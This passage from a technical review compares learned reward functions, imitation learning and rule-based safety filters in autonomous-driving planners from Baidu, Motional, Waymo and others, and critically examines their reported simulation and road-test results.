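Suppose the human driver behind the slow vehicle follows trajectory A, and the random trajectories are B and C. With a closeness weight of 1 and a delay weight of 2, A's cost is 0.4 higher than B's and 0.7 higher than C's, so the loss is 1.1. With the weights swapped, A's cost is lower by the same amounts, and the loss is −0.055. Training therefore concentrates on comparisons where the human's trajectory has the higher cost, and gains little from widening the gap where its cost is already lower.

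The algorithm compares the human trajectory with the random ones only within a scene. Suppose a driver on an empty road has a closeness of 0.1 when the random trajectories average 0.2, and in heavy traffic has 0.6 when they average 0.8. The driver keeps more distance than the random trajectories do in both scenes. If the algorithm pooled the scenes, no cut-off on closeness would separate the human from the random trajectories, because the human's 0.6 in heavy traffic is higher than the random average of 0.2 on the empty road.

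Baidu applied the method to the part of its Apollo planner that chooses a speed profile along a given path. The cost function is a neural network with 21 input features and a hidden layer of 15 nodes. It evaluates the trajectory at 18 moments over about eight seconds and learns how much each moment should count. To train it, the team turned more than 1,000 hours of expert driving into 2.8 billion comparisons with random trajectories.

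Fan and colleagues tested the result in more than 3,400 simulated cases, including stopping, yielding and overtaking. They compared it with a network trained to distinguish human from random trajectories without regard to the scene. There were no collisions with either. The network trained scene by scene kept longitudinal jerk within the chosen limit 97.8% of the time, against 71.2% for the other, and longitudinal acceleration 99.3% of the time, against 86.8%. Lateral acceleration and jerk hardly differed, as expected from a method that tunes only the speed.

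These results support comparing trajectories within a scene, but they do not show that the learned function beats an expert-tuned one, because the experiment did not include one. Fan and colleagues also did not measure how much manual work the method saved. They report that cars using the learned function drove more than 25,000 miles on public roads between April and July 2018 and performed well, but they give no figures on interventions or comfort.

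Fan and colleagues value random trajectories because they include rare and difficult cases that a planner's own best trajectories would miss. But many random trajectories are plainly bad, and almost any reasonable cost function ranks a human driver above a car that stops abruptly for no reason. Choosing between A and B is harder and depends on the exact weights. To learn those weights, the algorithm needs enough candidates that a competent driver might have considered.

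### One reward for everyone or one for each driver

Both companies treated their recordings as examples of good driving in general. Kuderer and colleagues instead wanted to reproduce the styles of individual drivers. Huang and colleagues later used highway recordings to test how much a personal reward function adds. They cut each driver's trajectory into 50 five-second clips, trained on 35 and tested on the other 15. They approximated Z with around 30 candidates per clip, which combined different target speeds with the available lanes.

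Across 100 drivers, the predicted position at the end of the five seconds was off by an average of 2.07 metres with personal weights and 2.68 metres with a single set of weights learned from 20 vehicles. The average error was 4.50 metres with a pair of standard hand-written models for following and changing lanes, and 4.99 metres assuming constant velocity.

The scoring favoured the learned rewards, because Huang and colleagues counted the best of their three most probable trajectories but gave each hand-written model only one attempt. The advantage of personal weights is also doubtful. Each vehicle was on camera for about 50 to 70 seconds, so 50 clips of five seconds must overlap heavily. With a random split, most test clips share some of their driving with the training clips. The personal weights may therefore reflect one minute of traffic as much as a lasting preference. The shared weights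 benefited much less from this overlap.

Other cars add a difficulty that Volkswagen's static scenes avoided. During learning, Huang and colleagues let the surrounding vehicles follow their recorded paths unless the candidate trajectory forced them to brake, but a planner on the road has to predict those paths. When the researchers replaced the recordings with a forecast in the test, the error rose from 2.07 to 2.32 metres with personal weights and from 2.68 to 2.72 metres with shared weights. The personal weights were still more accurate, but their lead shrank by about a third. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) address the problem with a neural network that predicts how other road users would respond to each candidate trajectory. They report that this improved planning in city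 traffic.

Even in the highway study, the researchers set the collision weight by hand. They fixed it at −10 because this predicted the drivers' behavior better than a learned weight did. Recordings without crashes contain little information about how large the weight should be.

### What "better than expert tuning" means

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that their learned reward functions outperform manual expert tuning. They measure distance from a human drive, so a planner scores best by copying the human exactly. If the driver wanders 30 centimetres towards the curb while reading a sign, a planner that stays in the centre of the lane has an error of 30 centimetres. The manually tuned weights would likewise score worse if the expert had made the car smoother or more cautious than a human driver.

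The comparison also favors the learned weights, because maximum-entropy IRL makes trajectories like the human's more probable, and the test measures how close trajectories are to the human's. Nothing in the paper suggests that the expert was trying to minimize this distance. The 22% reduction is good evidence that the learned weights imitate a driver on a straight road better than the expert's weights do, but weak evidence that anyone would prefer the ride.

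Measuring closeness to a human drive still has advantages. It requires no raters or hand-written score, and a large distance is a warning that something is wrong. Huang and colleagues argue that other drivers can predict an automated car more easily if it behaves like a human. Rosbach and colleagues also used the expert's own reward function to score the trajectories from all their reward functions. Trajectories closer to the human drive tended to score higher, so on these roads the expert and the human driver largely agreed on what good driving was.

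That agreement is easiest to get on an empty road. In traffic, human drivers tailgate and cut in, so scoring a planner on how closely it matches them rewards it for doing the same. Baidu's simulation avoids this problem by measuring collisions, speeding and jerk directly, but it again relies on thresholds that engineers chose. To find out whether learned weights are better than an expert's, a company could have passengers compare rides with each in ordinary traffic, without telling them which is which, and also count safety interventions. Neither Volkswagen's paper nor Baidu's reports such a test.

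## Motional's learned driving style beneath a rule-based safety filter

In Wu and colleagues' merging scenes, the sampler ruled out collisions, so the learned weights were not needed to prevent them. Motional, Hyundai's robotaxi company, deliberately uses a similar division in its planner DriveIRL, where fixed rules discard dangerous trajectories and a learned reward is used to choose among the rest. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) present DriveIRL as the first IRL-based planner to drive a car in dense city traffic. They consider obvious dangers easy to rule out by hand, so they use learning only for what is hard to specify, such as speed profiles and clearances.

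### From 150 candidates to one

In a typical scene, DriveIRL generates 50 to 150 trajectories. Each follows the planned route at a constant acceleration, ranging from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s², and returns to the lane center if the car has drifted. The trajectories therefore differ mainly in speed.

The safety filter then tests every candidate. It assumes the car follows the candidate for 1 second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while all other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s² from the start. The car's braking builds up with a jerk of at most 3.5 m/s³. If the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres, the filter discards the candidate.

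Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The car ahead stops after 14.3 metres. If the automated car holds its speed for the first second, it stops after 33.5 metres, so it needs a gap of

33.5 − 14.3 + 1.5 = 20.7 metres

At a gap of 17 metres, the filter discards the candidate that holds its speed but keeps one that slows at 1 m/s², because that one needs a gap of only about 14 metres.

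Phan-Minh and colleagues describe this as a recursive safety guarantee. After following a trajectory the filter accepts for one second, the car can still brake to a stop without hitting the car ahead, and the next round of planning starts from its state at the end of that second.

A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the surviving candidates. Its inputs are six groups of features: time to collision, the gap and speeds relative to the vehicle ahead, maximum jerk, maximum lateral acceleration, compliance with the speed limit, and continuity with the car's motion over the past second. Training uses the maximum-entropy formula and gives extra weight to scenes where the network still assigns the expert's choice a low probability.

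The data are 182,032 clips of 11 seconds each, about 556 hours in total, of an expert driving in central Las Vegas. The team used three-fifths of the clips for training. It left out lane changes because it mainly wanted the car to learn to follow other vehicles. The car did not move in 29% of the clips, and in 6% it came within 1.7 seconds of the vehicle ahead.

### A limit on how bad a crash can look

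The network passes each feature's score through a tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The total is

reward = sum over the features of (learned weight × score between −1 and 1)

The time-to-collision term can drop by at most twice its weight, however short the time to collision. If its weight is 3 and the other five features each have a weight of 1, a trajectory that is about to crash loses at most 6 points on time to collision compared with a safe one, and could in principle gain up to 10 on comfort, speed and the other features. The network combines information across features before scoring them, so an imminent crash can also lower the other scores. But the total still has a fixed minimum, and once a score is close to −1, a crash at 50 km/h is penalized hardly more than a bump at 5 km/h.

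Le Large and colleagues avoid this problem in the Mosaic planner by multiplying the rest of the score by three safety scores, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero, however comfortable the trajectory is. DriveIRL's learned reward has no such factor, so only the filter can rule out a candidate completely.

### What the learned score depends on

Phan-Minh and colleagues removed or changed parts of the system and tested each version in closed-loop simulation on 1,000 ten-second scenes. The collision and tailgating columns show the share of scenes in which each occurred. Higher comfort scores are better.

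| Version | Collisions | Tailgating | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.840 |
| No time-to-collision feature | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.790 |
| Possibly unsafe demonstrations admitted | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.823 |
| Human's exact path as the demonstration | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.553 |
| No feature for continuity with past motion | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.697 |

A rate of 0.001 corresponds to one scene, so the difference between 0.001 and 0.005 could easily be chance. The increases to 36 and 55 scenes are too large to be chance.

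The unsafe demonstrations arise because DriveIRL, like Volkswagen's planner, treats the candidate closest to the human's path as the demonstration, and that candidate can crash even though the experts did not crash in the recordings. If the human braked just in time, the closest candidate may brake slightly too late, and the network then learns to assign a higher reward to a collision. DriveIRL avoids this by discarding unsafe candidates before it selects the closest one, so the learned reward needs hand-written safety rules during training as well as on the road.

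The human's exact path is not among the candidates the planner can choose from, and the network trained on that path picks much less comfortable candidates.

On a separate test set of 3,000 scenes, the filter reduced the collision rate from 0.003 to 0.001, or from about nine scenes to three. The tailgating rate fell from 0.017 to 0.006, or from about 51 scenes to 18. Much of this improvement follows from the definition, because the test counts a car as tailgating if it comes within 1.5 metres of the vehicle ahead, the same distance that the filter enforces. Comfort fell slightly, from 0.830 to 0.815, and progress from 0.986 to 0.971.

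The researchers also tested the Intelligent Driver Model, a hand-written formula for following another car. With this formula, the car collided in 0.005 of the scenes and tailgated in 0.019, nearly the same as with the learned score without the filter. Its comfort score was higher, at 0.898, but its path was almost twice as far from the human's, with an error of 4.48 compared with 2.35. In these scenes, learning made the car drive much more like the expert, but there was little evidence that it made the car safer than the simple formula did.

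### Two takeovers in 8.8 miles

The team then drove DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip, among cut-ins and hotel drop-off zones. The car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter and 6.9 of 8.5 miles with it. The safety driver had to take over in certain situations, such as at construction zones and bus stops, regardless of what the planner did. Apart from these, the driver took over twice for undesired behavior without the filter and never with it.

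These drives were too short to measure the filter's effect. At a rate of two takeovers in 8.8 miles, a car would have about a one-in-five chance of completing 6.9 miles without a takeover. In the captions for its road videos, the team also mentions a sharp cut-in that the planner mishandled, and a hard stop after which the driver took over to keep a comfortable distance.

Three years later, Motional published a longer test in *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which compared DriveIRL with a successor that replaces the candidate generator. The team had found that most of DriveIRL's candidates accelerate or brake too much for the situation, and that the filter sometimes leaves no suitable ones.

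TreeIRL generates its candidates by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds plans step by step and mostly explores the branches that have scored well so far. The search controls only the car's speed along the lane. For every half second of an eight-second plan, it picks one of five jerk values, so there are about 150 billion possible sequences. It runs 400 iterations in about 10 milliseconds and passes 100 promising trajectories to a learned scorer. This scorer is similar to DriveIRL's and was trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving.

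The search uses a separate reward that engineers wrote by hand. Its weights are 10 each for collisions and clearance, 0.2 for acceleration, 0.1 for speed and 0.05 for jerk. The collision penalty grows with the square of the closing speed. Hitting a car at a closing speed of 10 m/s adds a penalty of 1,000 before scaling, while driving 10 m/s below the speed limit adds 1. The search therefore avoids collisions, but the reward doesn't forbid them. IRL was supposed to replace hand-set weights like these, and Tomov and colleagues suggest learning this reward from data too.

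They tested four planners on public roads in Las Vegas, each for 64 to 268 miles. The table converts their results into events per 100 miles.

| Event | DriveIRL, no filter | DriveIRL with filter | Tree search alone | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safety takeovers | 70 | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Takeovers to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead | 39 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Takeovers after cut-ins | 19 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
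| Takeovers at traffic lights | 12 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Reports of driving too slowly | 17 | 35 | 0 | 1 |
| Reports of discomfort | 57 | 95 | 71 | 41 |

The filter nearly eliminated takeovers in situations where the car gets too close to a vehicle ahead, which its rule covers. It made less difference at traffic lights, which the rule does not cover. It also doubled reports of slow driving and raised reports of discomfort by two-thirds, although Phan-Minh and colleagues had written that the filter would not compromise comfort. Tomov and colleagues explain that the candidates left after filtering may be too few and too similar to include a comfortable one.

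TreeIRL had the fewest safety takeovers and the fewest reports of discomfort from the test team. Tomov and colleagues put its safety advantage over unfiltered DriveIRL at close to two orders of magnitude. That is consistent with the drop in takeovers for vehicles ahead, but safety takeovers overall fell by a factor of about 12. A classifier, however, detected mildly uncomfortable braking more often with TreeIRL (once every 16 miles) than with unfiltered DriveIRL (once every 64 miles).

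The takeovers reflect the safety drivers' judgment, and later simulations showed that many of them were not needed to prevent a collision. The planners also used different software to turn the chosen trajectory into commands for the car, and DriveIRL's took longer to run. The table therefore compares complete systems, except for the two DriveIRL columns, which differ only in the filter.

Motional has since moved towards larger learned models. It describes its newer planner as a generator that proposes trajectories and a ranker that orders them, which preserves DriveIRL's basic structure. Its chief executive, Laura Major, said in 2026 that the company still combines rule-based software with end-to-end models, as InsideEVs reported. *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026) reports that the company began carrying Uber passengers without a human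 driver that December. The launch provides evidence about the whole vehicle and its operation, but hardly any about how well a learned ranking works by itself.

### Rules that replace the learned choice

A safety layer can also come after the learned planner. In *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), engineers at Woven Planet, a Toyota company, trained a network by imitation learning on 300 hours of driving. The network proposes a single trajectory, and a fallback layer checks whether the car can physically follow it, whether it breaks traffic rules, and whether it comes too close to the predicted positions of other road users. If the trajectory fails, the layer generates several simple alternatives along the lane, discards any that fail the same checks, and picks the one closest to the original trajectory.

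DriveIRL uses its learned reward to rank the trajectories that pass the safety filter. When a check fails in SafetyNet, a rule based on geometric distance selects among the safe alternatives, without using anything learned from human driving to judge which is most natural.

Vitelli and colleagues measured the effect in simulation, in events per 1,000 miles.

| Event | Network alone | With fallback layer |
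|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving, well behind the human's pace | 213.9 | 277.0 |

With SafetyNet's layer, passive driving increased, as at Motional, but uncomfortable braking fell by 92%. One likely reason is that SafetyNet's checks include limits on jerk and acceleration, while DriveIRL's filter checks only the gap. Without the layer, the network also braked uncomfortably about once every three miles, which left a lot of room for improvement.

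During more than 150 miles of testing in San Francisco, the fallback layer controlled the car for about 7.9% of the driving time. In simulation, the layer kept collisions close to zero even for networks trained on less than 50 hours of data, which drove much worse without it. Vitelli and colleagues see this as an advantage because it lets a team test an immature planner safely. But a low collision rate with the layer switched on doesn't show that the network has learned to drive safely.

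### What the guarantee assumes

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed a more general outer rule called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turn five common-sense rules into mathematics: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

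gap = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² / (2 × b) − u² / (2 × B)

where v is the speed of the car behind, u the speed of the car ahead, and t the response time. The car behind may accelerate by up to a during the response time and then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking it expects from the car ahead. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

DriveIRL's filter closely resembles this formula. At 10 m/s, with a response time of 1 second, no acceleration and the filter's two braking rates, RSS requires 15.7 metres. The filter requires 20.7 metres, and its 1.5-metre margin and gradual braking account for the extra 5 metres.

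The proof that a car obeying RSS never hits the car ahead works by induction. The car starts with a safe gap. If the gap becomes unsafe, the car responds within time t and brakes until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The safe-gap formula makes the gap just long enough to prevent contact during the response and braking, and the same argument then repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to confirm the rule for driving along a lane.

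If the car ahead brakes harder than B, the proof fails. Raising B to 7 m/s² in the example increases the required gap from 15.7 to 22.9 metres. With no limit on B, the gap becomes 30 metres, the distance needed to stop behind a stationary car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that such caution would make normal traffic impossible, and they want regulators to set the values. DriveIRL sets B to 3.5 m/s², although its own hardest-braking candidate brakes at 5 m/s². The car does have some safety margin, because it can also brake harder than the 2.5 m/s² that the filter assumes.

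Cut-ins are a problem even when nobody brakes unusually hard. A car that moves in five metres ahead immediately creates an unsafe gap and may leave no admissible trajectory. In 134 simulated scenes with difficult cut-ins, Tomov and colleagues found that DriveIRL had at-fault collisions in 34% without the filter and 16% with it. The other cars replayed recordings and could not react, so some of these collisions may be unrealistic. Under RSS, the driver who cut in would be at fault for many such accidents. RSS is meant to guarantee that the automated car will not cause an accident, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that no car can be sure of never being in one.

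Despite these conditions, a rule-based filter has an advantage over a learned score. If the two are separate, engineers can retrain the score as often as they like without invalidating the proof about the filter. Evidence from road tests alone would have to be gathered again after any change to the planning software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents with human drivers at about one per million hours, so showing that an automated car is as safe would take at least 30 million miles of testing, compared with the 268 miles of TreeIRL's road test. Showing that it is a thousand times safer would take 30 billion.

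### Habits within the permitted range

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as requiring cars to avoid aggressive driving while permitting them to drive assertively. The planner then determines how assertively the car drives. If a car is 40 metres behind another and both are travelling at 10 m/s, DriveIRL's filter allows the car to hold its speed, accelerate to close the gap, or brake hard for no reason. A score learned from impatient drivers could favor closing the gap, and one learned from hesitant drivers could favor braking. The filter checks only the gap ahead, so it does not protect a driver behind if the car brakes needlessly.

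Such habits can also use up the margin the rules depend on. In one simulated failure of SafetyNet, the learned planner had steered the car close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic, which no rule prohibited. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback trajectory could not keep a comfortable distance from it.

The filter also rules out some ordinary human driving. When two cars travel at the same speed, DriveIRL's rule requires a gap of at least about 1.9 seconds between them. The expert was within 1.7 seconds of the car ahead in 6% of the clips. In those situations, staying close may score higher, but the filter makes the car drop back, which could explain some of the reports of slow driving. To bring the style closer to the expert's, engineers would have to relax the filter's assumptions, which would weaken its guarantee.

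Relaxing the filter would also let through trajectories that the scorer may rank badly. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* points out that scorers usually train on a planner's own proposals, which overlap heavily and rarely collide, so they see few examples near the boundary between safe and unsafe driving. The paper addresses this by adding specially designed trajectories to the training set. TreeIRL's search is designed to focus on suitable trajectories, so its scorer could have the same weakness.

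## Waymo's combination of imitation with collision penalties

Motional's filter applies hand-written safety rules while the car drives, whereas researchers at Waymo, Google and Berkeley build theirs into training. Their method, BC-SAC, trains a policy to copy human drivers and to avoid collisions in simulation. The researchers wrote the reward by hand rather than inferring it from the recordings, and it covers only two dangers. The policy is meant to learn everything else from human driving.

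### Why copying fails in rare scenes

A policy that copies human actions learns what to do in a situation from examples of it, but recordings of competent drivers contain few dangerous situations. The recordings also do not mark any action as unsafe. They show a driver leaving room beside a double-parked car, but not what happens to a driver who doesn't. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Imitation Is Not Enough* that the policy may therefore respond unpredictably in an unusual scene.

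The usual ways of measuring imitation error make this worse. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an emergency stop. A planned trajectory that runs two metres ahead of the human's may hit the car in front, while one that stays two metres behind is probably harmless, yet mean squared error penalizes both equally. *ReCogDrive* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a rare turn that experts took along different paths. A policy that minimizes average error can learn a path in between that no expert drove and that may be unsafe.

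A policy can also copy human driving well by continuing the car's recent motion, which often predicts the human's next action because most driving is steady. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn that policies learn this shortcut and then react too little to an approaching collision.

In Waymo's own tests, imitation alone did worse in more dangerous scenes. A policy trained only to imitate, using all the available data, hit something or left the road in 5.1% of the hardest half of the test scenes and 9.7% of the hardest 1%.

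### Two terms in one objective

BC-SAC looks for the policy that maximizes

expected total reward + λ × average log-probability of the recorded human actions

The policy collects the reward by driving in simulation, so it learns from the consequences of its own actions. The second term increases with the probability the policy assigns to the human's recorded actions. The weight λ sets the trade-off between avoiding penalties and imitating the human. The method is ordinary reinforcement learning at λ = 0 and almost pure imitation when λ is very large.

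BC-SAC combines behavior cloning with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains two networks. The critic estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and the actor learns to choose actions with high estimates. Lu and colleagues run one imitation update for every eight reward updates. They found settings like this ratio by grid search, which tries many combinations.

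The reward is the sum of two terms, with distances in metres:

collision term = min(distance to the nearest vehicle − 1, 0)

off-road term = −1 − distance beyond the road edge, limited to the range from −2 to 0

The collision term is 0 while the car is at least a metre from other vehicles, −0.5 at half a metre and −1 on contact. In the off-road term, the distance to the road edge is negative while the car is on the road, so the term is 0 a metre or more inside the edge, −1 on the edge and −2 a metre or more outside it.

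The penalty per time step is at most 1 for touching another vehicle and 2 for being a metre off the road. Suppose another car cuts in, and the automated car can either hit it or swerve a metre onto an empty verge. Three time steps of contact add up to a penalty of at most 3, while a second on the verge adds up to 30, assuming 15 steps per second as in the recordings. Discounting later penalties by a factor of 0.92 per step reduces the totals to about 3 and 18. The collision still has the smaller penalty, and its penalty per step does not depend on the speed of impact. Most people would presumably choose the verge unless there were a wall or a pedestrian on it, but the off-road penalty is the same in all these cases.

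### Can imitation make so simple a reward sufficient?

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to write a reward for good driving in general. They argue that they don't need one, because the policy learns mostly from imitation and so the reward only has to cover safety. Imitation and the reward both shape the policy in situations the recordings cover, but the reward dominates in unfamiliar ones.

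The argument is older than BC-SAC. In *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (2020), Cao, Bıyık and colleagues trained separate policies to imitate driving modes such as aggressive and timid, then used reinforcement learning to switch between them. Their reward contained only a time penalty and a very large collision penalty. They did not penalize jerk because the demonstrators already drove smoothly.

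Without imitation, a reward may have to contain much more. *DeFIX* (Dagdanov, Eksen and colleagues, 2022), from the same year as BC-SAC, trained reinforcement learning agents to take over at places where an imitation policy had failed. The agents learned without imitating anyone, using a reward that covers speed, braking for red lights and distance from the route, and subtracts 100 for standing still for a minute and 1,500 for a collision. The team set these weights by experiment.

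The case for a simple reward is convincing for ordinary driving style. BC-SAC's reward omits lane position and smoothness, but the recordings contain many examples of both. The case is weaker for emergencies, because the reward matters most where there are few human examples. If the car has to choose between a collision and driving onto the verge, imitation may not correct the reward's ranking of the two.

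The reward also has no term for progress. It passes the preference-ordering test described earlier, since a car parked on a clear road receives 0 and a crash receives less. But even a perfect trip cannot receive more than 0, so without imitation, training would not favor driving over staying parked.

### What happened in San Francisco's recorded traffic

The data covered more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Lu and colleagues put all driving by the same vehicle on the same day into either the training set or the test set, which avoids the overlap that weakens some of the studies described above. Other road users followed their recorded movements and did not react to the automated car.

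The team found difficult scenes with a classifier trained on human labels. It predicts whether a scene would end in a collision or near miss if Waymo's internal planner drove it in simulation, so the scores reflect difficulty for that planner. The team used the highest-scoring 1%, 10% and 50% of scenes for separate training and test sets.

All methods in the following table trained on the most difficult 10%, which gave the best results overall. The percentages are the share of test scenes that included a collision or a departure from the road. Closed-loop imitation (MGAIL) trains the policy in simulation until its situations and actions resemble the human's. Route progress is the distance covered relative to the human, measured on all scenes.

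| Method | Most difficult 1% | Most difficult 10% | Most difficult 50% | All scenes | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the most difficult scenes, BC-SAC had a failure rate of 2.59%, compared with 4.21% for closed-loop imitation. This reduction of more than 38% is the paper's headline result. Compared with plain imitation, the reduction is 55%. The set contains about 1,200 scenes, so BC-SAC failed on roughly 31 and closed-loop imitation on roughly 51, averaged over three training runs.

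On the full test set, closed-loop imitation, the better imitation method, failed slightly less often than BC-SAC, but the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. BC-SAC also covered less ground, so in ordinary traffic the penalties made the car slower without making it measurably safer than closed-loop imitation. The full test set and the ranked sets come from different periods, so their results are not directly comparable.

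Reinforcement learning alone covered only 71% of the human's distance, as expected with a reward that did not include progress. It also swerved and accelerated abruptly. Adding imitation brought the distributions of steering and acceleration close to those in the recordings, which supports the claim that a planner can learn driving style from human demonstrations.

The reward helped most where data were scarce. On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed in 3.61% of cases after training on only the 40,000 segments in the hardest 1%, and in 3.72% after training on all 6.4 million. Plain imitation failed in 7.66% and 9.74% of cases, respectively.

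Lu and colleagues also examined a small sample of failures, 40 for each of two methods by their counts. Closed-loop imitation had 16 sideswipes and 8 departures from the road, compared with 8 and 2 for BC-SAC. The reward penalizes both kinds of failure. It does not cover lane rules, and BC-SAC had seven collisions after entering a lane wrongly, while closed-loop imitation had none. In another 15 of BC-SAC's failures, a replayed vehicle hit the automated car because the automated car was no longer where the human driver had been. Some of these may be artifacts of the replay, since a real driver might have braked. Others may be realistic rear-end collisions caused by the automated car slowing unexpectedly.

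To see which design choices mattered, the team varied them one at a time on a tenth of the difficult training data:

- The failure rate was lowest at an intermediate λ. The team had to find that value by trial.
- A reward of −1 for a collision or road departure and 0 otherwise led to more failures than the graded version, which starts to penalize the car before anything has happened.
- Roughly equal weights on the collision and off-road terms worked best.
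- A small reward for progress made the car cover much more distance with little loss of safety, while a large one made it less safe.

The result for progress shows that imitation had not fully made up for the missing term. The result for equal weights does not show whether a collision should be penalized more heavily than leaving the road, because the failure rate counts a serious crash and a wheel slightly over the road edge equally, as one failed scene each.

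### The same recipe with better simulators

BC-SAC received the positions of other vehicles as input. In RAD, Gao and colleagues at Huazhong University and Horizon Robotics combine imitation with collision penalties to train a policy that drives from camera images. They reconstructed 4,305 clips of risky, dense traffic as photorealistic 3D scenes, trained the policy in 3,968 and tested it in the other 337.

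RAD's reward has four penalties. Two are for hitting moving and stationary objects, and two are for when the car's position or heading differs too much from the human driver's in the same clip. The reward therefore depends partly on human driving, but engineers chose the penalties and the permitted deviations. The planner also continues to imitate 2,000 hours of expert driving during training.

The collision rate depended heavily on the mix of imitation and reinforcement learning updates. Imitation alone led to collisions in 22.9% of the test scenes, and reinforcement learning alone in 14.3%. Four reinforcement learning updates for each imitation update reduced the rate to 8.9%, but eight raised it to 12.5%. With only 337 scenes, the difference between these two ratios is about 12 collisions and could be chance. The paper claims a collision rate three times lower than that of other imitation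 methods. RAD collided about 2.6 times less often than its own imitation-only version, but with more longitudinal jerk.

The penalties for leaving the human's path did not reduce collisions without the penalty for hitting moving objects. When that penalty was removed, the collision rate was 23.8%, about the same as with imitation alone. With only that penalty, the rate was 17.2%, nearly twice the rate with all four. Staying near the human's path may help partly because of how the test works, since RAD's other road users also replay recordings and a car that strays is more likely to be hit.

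In self-play, copies of the same policy drive all the vehicles, so training needs no replayed traffic. The copies may settle on conventions that work only with each other. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to do so in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. An earlier self-play system, GIGAFLOW, needed nine individually tuned reward terms to drive naturally.

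Their alternative uses a reward of +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first train a policy to imitate a small amount of human driving, then freeze it. They then train a new policy through self-play, with a penalty that grows as its action probabilities move away from those of the frozen policy. BC-SAC's imitation term compares the policy with people only in recorded situations, whereas this penalty applies in every situation the new policy reaches, including those where the frozen policy has to extrapolate.

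*Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) had tried this on 200 scenes with 140 million simulated steps. The newer study used 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. It then tested the policies among replayed human traffic.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Leaves the road | Reaches the goal without either |
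|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut the self-play policy's at-fault collisions by two-thirds. An imitation method trained on 52 days of driving had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. But the self-play policy also left the road more often, so its overall success rate hardly changed. The reward applies the same penalty of 1 to both events, so exchanging one for the other does not raise it, though anyone who considers collisions worse would see an improvement.

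### A benchmark score as the reward

Several recent planners replace separate penalties with the score of NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving. Its simulator plays each trajectory forward for four seconds without letting other road users react, and calculates

score = no at-fault collision × stays on the drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each part lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the total by 100. As in Mosaic, a zero on either of the first two parts makes the total zero. Human drivers score 94.8 and lose nearly all of the other 5.2 points on progress, although a person's choice of speed is not obviously an error.

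In ReCogDrive, from Huazhong University and Xiaomi, a vision-language model interprets the camera image and a second network generates the trajectory. Both first learn from data that includes human driving. The trajectory network then generates a group of trajectories, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Another term in the training objective keeps the network close to a reference policy, which limits how far it moves from what it learned by imitation.

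This last stage raised the score from 86.8 to 89.6. Most of the gain came from the subscores for staying on the drivable area (95.1 to 97.8) and for progress (81.1 to 83.5). The subscore for at-fault collisions did not improve (98.3 to 98.2).

AlphaDrive, which Jiang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, also trains a vision-language model in two stages, which Shang and colleagues describe as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It likewise compares outputs within a group, using the Group Relative Policy Optimization algorithm. In both systems, the vision-language model helps plan the drive but does not evaluate it.

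### Preferences without people

DriveDPO turns the NAVSIM score into preferences between trajectories. Its planner chooses from 8,192 candidates, which Shang and colleagues obtained by grouping recorded human trajectories. The first stage of training gives each candidate a target probability based on its similarity to the human's trajectory, with a weight of 0.1, and its NAVSIM score, with a weight of 1. Their formula simplifies to

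target probability ∝ score × exp(−0.1 × distance from the human's trajectory)

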